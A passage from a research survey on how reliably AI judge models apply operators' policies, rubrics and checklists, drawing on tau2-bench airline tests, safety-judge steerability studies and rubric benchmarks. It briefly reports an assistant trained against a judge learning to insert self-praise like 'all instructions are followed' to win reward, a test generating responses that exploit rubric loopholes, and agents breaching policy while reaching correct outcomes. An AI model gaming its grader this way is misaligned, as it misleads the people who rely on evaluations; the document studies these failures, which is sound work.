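Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the smaller judges on task correctness. It still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes but caught the other 5, perhaps by using general knowledge of how airlines work or hints in the conversation.

With the policy, the judge caught all 11. It also rejected 51 of the 53 episodes in which people had marked the decision about the database change as wrong, compared with 34 without the policy. But it rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that people had judged correct on all three questions, up from 11. Its agreement with people on task correctness fell by 0.156 (95% interval 0.041 to 0.270), and its agreement on policy compliance fell to 0.460, below the 0.688 it would have got by calling everything compliant.

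The policy changed this judge's behaviour mostly by making it reject more. A team that wanted to catch every forbidden change could have a person review all the judge's rejections, but in this sample that would save little work, because the person would have to reread at least 91 of the 120 episodes. The policy would also make the judge less useful for comparing two versions of an assistant, because Youden's J would fall from about 0.46 to 0.26 and the pass rate would reflect less of any real improvement.

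How much agreement fell depends on the label. An operator would probably care most about whether an episode was right in every respect, and agreement with that combined label fell only from 0.685 to 0.647 when GPT-5.6 Sol saw the policy. The fall on policy compliance looks worse partly because the judge gave a single verdict on the whole episode. If it failed an episode for a botched task and the policy label was "compliant", that counted as a disagreement.

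### Literal and outcome-based readings of a policy

The judge may not have been wrong about all 40 of those episodes. That depends on what "complied with the policy" means, which Im's two labellers had trouble settling.

In the first round, the two annotators agreed on policy compliance in 65.0% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.317. They then met and narrowed the criterion to whether the episode's final state complied with the policy, ignoring any missteps the agent had corrected along the way. After they relabelled the episodes separately, agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell slightly, to 0.306. Both annotators now said "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to about 63%. Their kappa on task correctness was higher, at 0.686.

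Im and a colleague at the same company settled their remaining disagreements in a meeting, so the final labels reflect a shared view more than two independent ones. When Im dropped every label that had needed discussion, the main results on task correctness and database changes held, but the ranking of the judges on policy compliance changed. Im makes no claim about which judge was best at grading compliance.

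Suppose the airline's policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a flight. An agent that skips this step but books the right flight leaves the database in the correct state. Under the outcome-based criterion, the labellers could count that as compliant, while a judge that applies the policy literally would fail it. Such breaches might account for many of the 40 rejections, since the benchmark's own scoring, which is based on results, failed only 9 of the same 55 episodes. But the judge may also have misread the policy or invented violations. Im did not test why it became so strict. The judge gave a reason with every verdict, so someone could sort the 40 rejections by the rule cited and check whether the agent had broken it.

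### A procedural rule that reversed a comparison

Li (2026) did examine the reasons in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a study of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Two older agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had each attempted 155 airline and retail tasks four times, giving 1,240 conversations. Four judges read the policy and the full conversation, including tool calls and their results. Li then compared their verdicts with the benchmark's reward, which depends on the final state of the database.

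Every judge had the policy, so the study can't show what the policy added, but it does show how much judges with a policy differ. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of them but rejected 79% of the successful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had similarly rejected 73% of the fully correct episodes in Im's test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell between GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol. These error rates imply balanced accuracies from 0.57 for GPT-6 Sol to about 0.74 for Claude Opus 5.5. A strong judge that sees the policy therefore doesn't always reject most successful conversations.

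GPT-6 Sol was also stricter with Claude than with GPT-4o. In the retail tasks, Claude succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 percentage points (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1). A developer who relied on this judge would have confidently chosen the worse agent. The other three judges picked the right agent but exaggerated its lead.

Li traced the reversal to one rule. The tau-bench policies forbid the agent from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and did so 7.4 times on average in its successful retail conversations. GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations, and 0.5 times on average across them. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in 31.7% of those rejections. It never cited the rule when it rejected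 GPT-4o's successful conversations.

The success rates imply that Claude had about 391 successful conversations and GPT-4o about 348. GPT-6 Sol rejected roughly 90% of Claude's successful conversations and 68% of GPT-4o's. If it had passed the 111 or so in which it cited the rule, it would have rejected 61% of Claude's, which is below the 68% for GPT-4o. So the rule could account for the judge's preference for GPT-4o, but not for its general harshness. This calculation is rough because the judge might have rejected some of the 111 for other reasons. Li also did this analysis after seeing the results, and sorted the judge's reasons by keyword.

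The judge had a reason to penalize Claude for breaking this rule, since the rule was in the policy and Li had prompted the judge to assess whether the agent followed the policy. Breaking the rule doesn't affect the reward because it doesn't change the database. Because the judge and the reward measured different things, the judge's apparent error varied with the agents' habits.

Li tried to correct the scores by measuring each judge's error rates on one agent and using them to adjust the other agent's score. Across all four judges and both directions, the adjusted result was further from the truth than the raw one in all 16 comparisons. In retail, the adjusted comparisons were wrong by 46 points on average. Error rates measured on GPT-4o's conversations barely reflect how a judge handles violations of a rule that GPT-4o seldom broke.

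Combining the judges worked better. When Li passed a conversation only if at least three of the four judges accepted it, the measured gap between the agents was within 2.7 points of the true gap in airline and 0.5 in retail. The judges' errors happened to be in opposite directions on these tests. On the coding tasks in the same study, their errors tended to be in the same direction, and comparisons based on a majority vote were off by 4.3 points on average, compared with 3.8 for individual judges.

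### Which rules the operator cares about

An airline's agent can break procedure and still leave the database correct, for example by calling a tool and writing a message in the same turn, or by changing a customer's flight without asking. The airline probably cares little about the first breach if the customer gets the right booking, but it is likely to care a great deal about the second. A judge that applies the policy literally would fail both conversations, and one that checks only the outcome would pass both, so neither matches what the airline wants.

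Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, a benchmark of how well models build agents for businesses, separate out some of the rules that matter. In their version of the tau2-bench airline tasks, a judge checks safeguards such as these:

- The agent gets explicit confirmation before any booking, change, cancellation or refund.
- It offers no compensation unless the customer asks.
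- It checks eligibility itself, because the tools don't enforce the policy.
- It refuses out-of-policy requests or hands them to a human, even when the customer pushes back.

The rule about tools and messages is not on their list. Neither these checks nor a separate judge of policy compliance affects an agent's score. As in the original benchmark, the score depends only on the final database and on whether the agent told the customer every required fact, so an agent can get full marks even if it changed a booking without permission.

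Some evidence suggests that a correct final result can hide policy violations. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues of the same airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database violated the policy even though the final state was correct. So when a judge that has read the policy fails a response that an outcome-based label passes, the judge may sometimes be right. None of these studies consulted an operator, so we don't know how many of these violations an operator would mind.

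An operator could reduce the problem by marking which rules are strict and which are matters of style or engineering. The judge may still not apply the distinction, since some judges use their own standard even when the prompt gives a different one.

### Where the policy is silent

Im's and Li's tests are also limited as evidence about operator intent because they don't cover requests like the bereaved traveller's, where there is no rule to find. Each tau-bench or tau2-bench task has a correct result fixed in advance, and the judge's main difficulty is finding and applying the rule.

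The results give some reason to expect judges to grade such a case wrongly. A judge like GPT-4.1 mini, which passed forbidden cancellations even when given the policy, would probably also pass a polite promise of a refund that no rule expressly forbids. A judge as strict as GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely to catch the promise, but it might also fail the response that transfers the customer to a human agent. Both predictions go beyond the data, since nobody tested these judges on such a case.

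The operator's document may also omit something because its writer didn't find out what the business wanted. In AppSci-Bench, a model has to build an agent after interviewing a simulated business user, who describes the task broadly and reveals details only when asked. Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models, obtaining 65% of the relevant requirements, compared with 83% for people who tried the same tasks. When Srivastava and colleagues gave two Claude models the full specification instead of an interview, the agents those models built scored between 6.8 and 19.8 points higher, although the team did not test whether this exceeded the normal variation between builds.

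If such a model wrote the airline's system prompt, the prompt could omit about a third of the airline's requirements, and a judge given that prompt couldn't detect the omissions.

None of these studies varies the system prompt shown to a judge on cases that people have labelled for operator intent. Im's comparison comes closest, but its labels cover the task, the written policy and the database, and it does not separate requests that the policy settles from those it leaves open. A direct test could start by sorting labelled responses into three groups: those whose label follows from the system prompt, those whose label contradicts it, and those the prompt does not cover. In the airline example, a response that ignores the refund form belongs in the first group if it is labelled "bad" and in the second if it is labelled "good". A "good" label would mean that either the label is wrong or the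 airline doesn't mean its instruction literally.

Running the same judge with and without the system prompt would then measure the prompt's effect separately for each group. The prompt should help most where the label follows from it. Where the label contradicts the prompt, a judge that reads the prompt literally should do worse with it than without it. The transfer to a human agent falls in the third group, where the judge can learn from the prompt what the assistant is for but not whether the airline would accept the response.

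## Whether judges apply a written rubric or their own standard

An airline that accepts transfers to its staff could write in its rubric that "passing the customer to a human agent counts as help." This affects the grade only if the judge applies it. Every judge also has its own standard, a general idea of a good reply that it acquired in training, and it may grade by that instead. When both lead to the same verdict, you can't tell from the verdict which one the judge used.

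### When a detailed rubric adds little

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, measured how much judges gain from detailed instructions. They used eight collections of texts that people had already scored, including news summaries, stories, chat replies and solutions to reasoning problems. The scores covered 34 criteria, such as fluency, empathy and logical correctness. Most of the judges scored the texts with three prompts:

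- The generic prompt asked for a quality score from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good).
- The criterion prompt added the name of the criterion, such as "Logicality", without explaining it.
- The full-rubric prompt added a definition and a description of each score. For logicality, a 1 meant that the story was "full of absurd things" and a 5 that it agreed completely with common sense.

The team averaged 20 judge scores for each text and computed the Pearson correlation between these averages and the human scores, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, reached 0.414 with the generic prompt, 0.468 with the criterion prompt and 0.469 with the full rubric, so almost all of its gain came from naming the criterion. The full rubric raised the correlation for two small open models, Llama 3 8B (by 0.058) and Mistral (by 0.052), but lowered it for Phi-3 Medium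 (by 0.033).

The judges may have ignored the rubrics, or the rubrics may have described a standard the judges already had. Rubrics helped more when the criterion was unusual, which supports the second explanation. Averaged over the judges, the full rubric raised the correlation from 0.369 to 0.376 on news summaries, which people had scored for familiar qualities such as fluency. On one collection of stories with less familiar criteria, it raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340.

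Murugadoss and colleagues also scored texts without a prompt, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. On criteria of textual quality, perplexity matched the human scores better than the judges' prompted scores did (0.51 against 0.44). A judge may therefore partly reward text that resembles its training data, regardless of the rubric.

These results date from 2024 and are weak evidence of how a judge would apply an operator's own rules. The rubrics came from the human annotators' guidelines and described qualities that most readers value, so a judge seldom had to reward something it would normally mark down. The correlation also wouldn't change if a rubric lowered every score by one point, even though many pass/fail verdicts could change.

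### Explaining terms the judge does not know

A prompt can give a judge facts about the item or a rule for grading it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested the two separately with 13 judges. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were trained specifically to judge safety. In the main tests, the judge read a user's request and a safety policy, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". Human annotators had recorded each request's topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under each new policy.

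They defined two measures:

- Context-sensitivity is the share of items on which the verdict changes when the prompt explains something in the request and the policy stays the same.
- Steerability is the share of items on which the verdict changes when the policy changes and the request stays the same.

In symbols, let f(x, c, s) be the judge's verdict on request x with explanation c under policy s. Over N requests,

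context-sensitivity = (number of requests where f(x, c, s) ≠ f(x, no explanation, s)) / N

steerability = (number of requests where f(x, c, s′) ≠ f(x, c, s)) / N.

Both measures count changed verdicts whether or not the change is correct. A judge that answered at random would score high on both, so the researchers also compared the verdicts with the labels.

One test of explanations used 194 English requests that contained slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, close to when many of the judges' training data ended. One request asked why everyone online was saying "learn Chinese". Sports fans use the phrase to taunt a player who is doing badly enough to end up at a Chinese club. Adding a short explanation of the term raised the judges' average F1 score by about 0.06. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that the judge catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right.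 OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse.

Explanations gave no consistent gain on a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. About half of these requests depended on local knowledge, but most of the judges probably already had it. Across both sets, judges were more likely to change their verdict when the request contained rare words. Explanations taken from other requests did little harm, unlike the wrong source passages in Kumar and colleagues' claim-checking test.

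This supports defining an airline's product names and internal terms in the judge's prompt. The judge can't use the rule that a "Saver Plus" fare allows one free change unless the prompt includes it, and the judge has no earlier information about that fare that would conflict with the rule.

### Changing the definition of "unsafe"

Alloula and colleagues found that removing the original policy from the prompt changed judges' accuracy by no more than about 0.02. The policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate, and treated neutral information on most of these topics as safe. It resembled the policies of the large AI developers, so the judges had probably learned a similar standard in training. They were much worse at adopting a new rule.

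The team then tried two altered definitions. Definition A counted every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Definition B counted any mention of the five topics as unsafe, including a request for self-harm support resources. On the multilingual requests, the correct verdict changed for more than 15% of items, but the judges changed only about 5% of their verdicts on average. Their accuracy against the new labels was up to 0.15 lower than under the original policy.

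Most judges could follow a strange rule when it didn't conflict with their training. Under one absurd policy, only content about ball sports was unsafe. Most judges applied it correctly to more than 95% of responses about sports and unrelated topics, although two of the safety-specific models did worse. The researchers then applied the same policy to the multilingual requests, all of which counted as safe under it, even the harmful ones. Most judges still followed it, but the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% wrong.

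The word "unsafe" may trigger the judge's own standard, so the researchers replaced it. They asked the judges to sort items into categories "1" and "2" and did not mention safety. Under the altered definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before. The table gives their average balanced accuracy in percent.

| Material judged | Original policy, safety labels | A, safety labels | A, neutral labels | B, safety labels | B, neutral labels |
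|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | 67.2 | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Responses to those requests | 72.6 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| Requests with new terms | 66.4 | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Responses to those requests | 65.7 | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Sorry-Bench responses | 78.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

Sorry-Bench is a public collection of responses to potentially harmful requests, and the team adapted the two definitions to its topics. Neutral labels improved accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons, but the largest change was a fall from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the level of chance. A prompt that gets a judge to change more verdicts can therefore still make it less accurate. The new labels may not explain the whole difference, because the neutral prompt also stated the outcome for each topic directly, whereas the original prompt first sorted content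 by severity.

The altered definitions did not always lower accuracy. With safety labels, accuracy was slightly higher under definition A than under the original policy in two of the five rows in the table.

GPT-5.2 was among the easiest judges to steer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the hardest. Judges that adapted to one definition tended to adapt to the other (correlations of 0.55 to 0.65). Steerability had no reliable relationship with accuracy under the original policy, so a developer who picks the judge that agrees best with ordinary safety labels may get one that follows an unusual rule poorly. The judges in this study date from 2024 to early 2026, and the standard prompt instructed them to answer without explaining. Newer models that reason before answering may follow altered rules better.

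### Operators with unusually strict or permissive rules

These results predict different errors for different operators. Suppose one airline lets its assistant promise bereaved travellers a partial refund. A judge whose own standard is that chat assistants should never commit a company to a payment may give the refund response a false fail, even when shown the airline's rule. If another airline wants every bereaved customer transferred to a person at once, with no advice from the assistant, the judge may give the guidance response a false pass despite the rule, because the response looks kind and useful.

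A rule that sends refund requests to a web form is more like the ball-sports policy. Few judges will have a strong standard of their own for web forms, so they are unlikely to override the rule.

Getting a judge to apply a written rubric instead of its own standard is probably harder for safety than for most business rules, because developers train models extensively on what counts as harmful and much less on how airlines handle refunds. In customer service, judges don't always apply their own standard. On tau2-bench, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected far more conversations once it had the operator's policy.

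A judge can make this kind of error and still have high overall accuracy if the unusual rule decides few conversations. The developer would learn more from a small test of only those conversations where the airline's rule and common practice lead to different verdicts. The developer could run the judge on them with the real rule, and again with the rule reversed, to see whether its verdicts follow the written rule.

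### Rewording a policy and changing its strictness

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports a similar test on records of AI agents at work. A judge is policy-invariant if its verdicts stay the same when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning, and change in the right direction when the meaning changes. The second requirement is needed because a judge that ignored the policy would still meet the first.

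For the rewording test, the team rewrote a safety policy in three ways. They restructured sentences, replaced words with equivalents ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moved the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the start. Three people checked that each rewrite kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and level of risk. The team also ran the original prompt three times to measure how often a verdict changed by chance, and subtracted that rate from the rate of change after rewording.

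For the strictness test, they kept the risks the same but moved the threshold, for example from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations".

| Judge | Verdicts changed on a plain rerun | Extra changes after equivalent rewording | Verdicts changed from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
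| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies, 515 correctly went from "unsafe" to "safe". So these judges did respond to the policy, which qualifies the more pessimistic result from Alloula and colleagues. The results may differ because a real company might adopt either the strict or the lenient policy, whereas definition B required a judge to call a request for support resources unsafe. Neither study tested this explanation.

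A judge can change its verdicts in the right direction but still change too many or too few. In the main sample, the human labels for half of the 300 records from one benchmark differed between a strict and a lenient reading. If the 200 records in the strictness test had a similar mix, and the two policies matched those readings, a perfect judge would have changed roughly half of its verdicts. DeepSeek would then have changed too many and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few.

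Rewording had a smaller effect, but one distinguishable from chance for three of the four main judges. Moving the exceptions changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts, and restructuring sentences changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini's. In one case, where an agent had correctly refused an illegal request, a judge's verdict changed when the exceptions moved to the front, although none of them applied. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes to the policy also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe".

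In Weng and colleagues' figures, the change in strictness affected at least four times as many verdicts as the rewording did, for every judge. These results don't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength".

They also report that 18% to 43% of changed verdicts were "unreasonable", meaning that the case was clear and the rewording equivalent. This share is hard to interpret. Half of the records were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, so changes spread evenly at random would put about 30% (0.5 × 0.6) in this group. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 31%, even though rewording changed no more of its verdicts than a plain rerun did. The study's overall reliability score, under which GPT-5.6 Sol counts as "fragile", depends heavily on this share. The extra changes after rewording, compared with a plain rerun, are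 better evidence, and for the four main judges they persisted in the clear cases alone.

If the airline reorganises its system prompt between two tests, some verdicts may change even though the rules and the assistant haven't. A comparison between two assistants should therefore use the same policy text for both. GPT-5.4 mini was the judge least affected by rewording of the first policy but the most affected by rewording of a second one, so a test on someone else's policy may not identify the most stable judge for the airline's own. All the policies tested were short, and results may differ for real system prompts with hundreds of clauses.

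### Longer prompts and stricter verdicts

A more detailed prompt can change how strict a judge is while barely changing its accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared three prompt lengths in their test on 600 exam answers. The minimal prompt gave a brief instruction, and the short prompt added more detailed instructions and four examples. The long prompt added grading principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples. Ten models used each prompt at two levels of reasoning effort, producing about 12,000 verdicts per prompt.

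Accuracy was 96.6% with the minimal prompt, 96.8% with the short one and 96.0% with the long one. The share of errors that were false passes fell from 81.3% to 73.3% and then to 52.4%. Nine of the ten models became stricter with the long prompt. Combining these shares with the published error totals gives approximate counts:

| Prompt | Total errors | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
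| Minimal | 406 | 330 | 76 |
| Short | 386 | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 475 | 249 | 226 |

The long prompt produced about a quarter fewer false passes than the minimal one, but three times as many false fails. An airline worried about mistaken promises might accept that tradeoff.

The long prompt also contained stricter rules, so its length alone may not have made the judges stricter. Under those rules, the judge had to check that the reasoning behind an answer was sound and treat the whole response as false if it contained one critical error, even if the final answer looked plausible. A judge that failed a correct answer for bad reasoning was therefore following its instructions.

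Whether such a verdict counts as an error depends on the label, and most labels came from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the majority verdict as the correct label. This method labelled 553 of the 600 answers, and people labelled the other 47. If the long prompt led a few judges to notice a flaw that the rest missed, the study counted their verdicts as false fails.

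About 125 of the roughly 150 additional false fails under the long prompt were on answers labelled by the judges' own votes. On the 47 answers labelled by people, accuracy was higher with the long prompt, rising from 61.8% to 66.3%, although prompt detail had no statistically significant effect on accuracy there. There is therefore good evidence that long prompts made judges stricter, but only weak evidence that they made judges less accurate.

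A detailed prompt helped more clearly when the same researchers had judges rate toxicity. Agreement with the human ratings (alpha) rose from 0.910 with the minimal prompt to 0.941 with the long one, while for sentiment it stayed at about 0.96. This resembles the earlier result for stories, where rubrics helped most with unusual criteria. The longer prompts also contained example sentences that people had already rated, so the judges may have learned as much from these as from the written instructions.

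### Clarifying a rubric without asking people

When several judges disagree about a response, a developer may suspect that the rubric is unclear and ask a model to clarify it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a version of this that uses no human labels:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric into separate clauses.
2. Five judges from three companies apply each clause to a set of practice items.
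3. The editor rewrites the clauses that caused the most disagreement, up to half of them and never more than five per rubric. It sees the disputed items and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it adds examples that all five judges passed or failed.
4. The same five judges grade new items with the edited rubric.

As a control, the editor made the same kind of edits to an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. This tested whether any gain came from fixing disputed clauses or just from adding explanations and examples.

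On a set of news summaries, the procedure raised agreement between the judges (alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646, a gain of 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Editing random clauses instead left alpha at 0.572. The judges' agreement with experts barely changed. Han and Kim measured it with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical. Tau fell from 0.501 to 0.494, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

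On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more after random clauses were edited than after the disputed ones were. None of these differences was clearly different from zero, so they don't show that the procedure did harm. The medical result is also a weak test, because the edited clauses applied to only 15% of the items. Three of the five judges were Claude models. The editor was too, and it may have produced wording that those judges tended to read the same way.

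The procedure can make judges agree on the wrong reading because nothing in it shows which reading people intended. Suppose the airline's rubric requires a response to "resolve the customer's problem", and the judges split over the transfer response. An editor could clarify the clause by saying that the assistant must solve the problem itself. All five judges might then agree that the transfer response fails, although the airline accepts it.

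Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean. They cite a study by Huynh and colleagues in which representative examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to improve agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduced it.

Some unclear wording is easy to fix without deciding what the operator wants. One medical clause was met only if the response did not ask follow-up questions. In a trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response had failed because it asked follow-up questions, but the negative wording led it to mark the clause as met.

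### Choosing criteria with human preferences

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) adds human judgement to the repair. It starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt and a record of which one people preferred. A model lists criteria on which the two responses differ, and repeated grouping and rewriting reduce thousands of these to a general rubric of about 20 criteria.

A criterion can distinguish two responses without showing which is better. Responses in a pair often differ in length, for instance, but people may prefer the longer one only half the time. The repair step therefore scores both responses on each criterion and keeps the criterion only if the preferred response scores higher in enough pairs. It drops the rest rather than rewriting them.

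For each of four datasets, the researchers built rubrics from 1,000 pairs and tested them on 3,000 others. Across the datasets, three judges and two prompt formats, the repair raised the share of human choices that the judge predicted correctly from 65.0% to 68.6%. Rubrics from five other methods scored between 67.5% and 68.7%, so the repaired PReMISE rubrics did about as well as those. The smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, did better with no rubric than with the repaired one.

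With the repaired rubric, agreement between judges fell slightly, from an alpha of 0.531 to 0.499, while their agreement with people rose. This is nearly the reverse of the result on the news summaries, which is another reason not to use agreement between judges as the target when improving a rubric.

Roy and colleagues also tested for loopholes by having one model write responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model checked whether each high-scoring response really violated that purpose. It verified exploits in 46.4% of attempts with the original rubric, and in 36.0% after the team added limits such as "do not reward" clauses and score caps. These changes left the judges about as good at predicting human choices as before (65.0% before and 64.9% after). People confirmed about 73% of the exploits the checking model reported.

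The main difficulty for an operator is deciding whose preferences to use. A bereaved traveller who compared the guidance response with the refund response might well choose the refund, and a rubric built from such choices would reward the assistant for promising refunds. The airline would need to collect choices from someone who can speak for it. It would also need to state the ban on unapproved refunds as a separate rule, because Roy and colleagues do not intend their method for hard policy constraints that should override preferences.

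## How accurately judges answer single checks on a checklist

An airline can turn its ban on unapproved refunds, and many of its other wishes, into yes/no checks. A rule such as all-must-pass then combines the judge's answers into a verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who built the *Autorubric* software for this kind of grading, name two practical advantages: a developer can measure which checks the judge answers reliably, and a failed check shows what to fix in the assistant.

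For the bereaved traveller, the airline might keep two of its earlier checks and add a third:

1. Does the response link to the refund form?
2. Does it avoid promising the customer money?
3. Does it respond appropriately to the death in the family?

The judge can answer the first check by looking for the link. The second takes a little more care, since "you may be able to get part of your fare back" is not quite a promise. The third needs interpretation. If the assistant writes "I'm sorry to hear that" and transfers the customer to a colleague, some people will find this appropriate and others curt.

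The operator knows best what it wants but may not have time to write checks for thousands of conversations, so it can hire experts or have a model write them. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did worse with checks they had written themselves than with checks written by people, and more computing time did not close the gap. When Meta trained a model on thousands of experts' checklists, its checks matched the experts' more closely, with F1 rising from 0.639 to 0.790.

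### Training a judge on people's answers

Meta built that model for *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well assistants follow complex instructions. Experts wrote its 1,645 conversations and a checklist for each. In 507 of them, the assistant has a system prompt with instructions on, for example, style, safety and the product it works in. These average 11 turns and 9.8 checks. Whoever wrote a conversation also wrote its checks, which should keep the checks close to what the writer meant.

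Under an all-must-pass rule, the best model, GPT-5, passed about 73% of the system-prompt conversations. That figure depends on the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, answering the checks correctly. To see whether training could produce a better judge, He and colleagues had people grade responses check by check and give a reason for each answer. They then trained Llama 4 Maverick in two stages:

- In the first stage, the model learned to reproduce the graders' answers and reasons on about 5,000 prompts.
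- In the second, it answered the checks for about 14,000 prompts itself and received a reward equal to the share of its answers that matched the graders'.

On responses held back from training, the model's average F1 against the human answers was 0.515 with prompting alone, 0.656 after the first stage of training and 0.728 after the second. This brought it level with o3-mini, a stronger model that was only prompted and scored 0.723. Neither model came close to full agreement with the human answers. Some of the gap may come from disagreement between the human graders, but He and colleagues don't report how often two graders agreed.

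Much of what the model learned may be graders' habits that the text of a check leaves out. Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment with chemistry exams also suggests this. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether students' answers met yes/no checks that teaching assistants had already graded. It was right on 78.0% of 819 decisions without examples and 80.7% with five graded examples. Earlier researchers had reached 86.8% by training RoBERTa, a far smaller and older model, on the teaching assistants' grades. An operator with a few hundred graded responses may therefore gain more by using them to train or instruct the judge than by paying for a larger model.

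A judge can also lose accuracy when developers use its answers to train an assistant. In He and colleagues' early experiments, the assistant learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge rewarded it for doing so. The team added two checks to every list, one for such self-praise and one for responses that broke off mid-sentence. They report that this reduced the problem, but they give examples and no measured rate.

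### Clear requirements

Judges are most accurate when the requirement is clear and the response plainly meets or breaks it. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of instruction following in long conversations, tested four judges on requirements about form, style and structure taken from real users' requests. It paired 500 requirements with 500 tasks. For each pair, two models each wrote one answer meant to satisfy the requirement and one meant to violate it, which gave one test set per model.

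The judges recognized 98.1% to 98.8% of the violations but only 84.9% to 91.1% of the compliant answers. The two kinds of answer were equally common, so overall accuracy and balanced accuracy were the same, ranging from 91.5% to 94.9%.

The way the team made the answers may explain part of the difference. A model told to break a requirement will probably break it obviously, while a real assistant may miss it by a few words. A model told to satisfy a requirement may fail to do so, and if the judge notices, its correct verdict is counted as a false fail. The team checked only some of the answers by hand, so the number of such cases is unknown.

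Canaverde and colleagues had also removed subjective requirements such as "Write a creative response." They kept a requirement only if three models agreed, in at least 70% of the tasks tried, on whether responses met it. Those three models were also among the four judges in the test, so the test used requirements on which most of the judges already tended to agree. The airline's check on responding appropriately to a death might not have passed this filter.

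### Long reports and coding sessions

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built the RuVerBench benchmark from real outputs and human labels. It has 2,458 items, each with one yes/no check. For 1,615 items, the judge reads a research report averaging about 7,000 tokens. For the other 843, it reads the record of a coding agent's work, averaging about 49,000 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.808). The team settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

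| Type of output | Best judge | Its balanced accuracy | Human annotators' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.947 | 0.945 |
| Coding sessions | GPT-5.4 | 0.894 | 0.905 |

So the best judges were about as accurate as the people. The coding checks on system and project rules are the most relevant to operators. On these, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored about 0.89, while Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.552.

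In one of the benchmark's examples, which Peng and colleagues condensed from a real case, the system prompt forbids the assistant to reveal secret keys or to mention this rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses and names the "strict" rule as its reason. The check is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing the system prompt. The judge answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret, but the correct answer was no.

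Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. Judges accepted partial evidence as full compliance, or they added demands that the check didn't contain. GPT-5.4 often made the second error on coding sessions by treating optional steps as compulsory. Suppose the airline's check read "If the customer asks for a refund, does the response link to the form?" A judge making the second error might fail a response for omitting the link even though the customer never mentioned a refund.

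The benchmark excludes the hardest questions of interpretation. Before labelling, the team removed about 6% of the checks because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, including any that called for a subjective preference.

### Disputed checks and system prompts

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looked for difficult checks instead. Its benchmark has 3,486 checks, of which 1,468 concern responses to system prompts, many of them from AdvancedIF. Four judges first answered each checklist as a whole, and the team discarded every check on which all four agreed. The judges then answered the remaining checks one at a time. If they now agreed on a check, it went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, two stronger models reviewed the judges' reasons, and the check went into the hard set if those two models gave the same answer.

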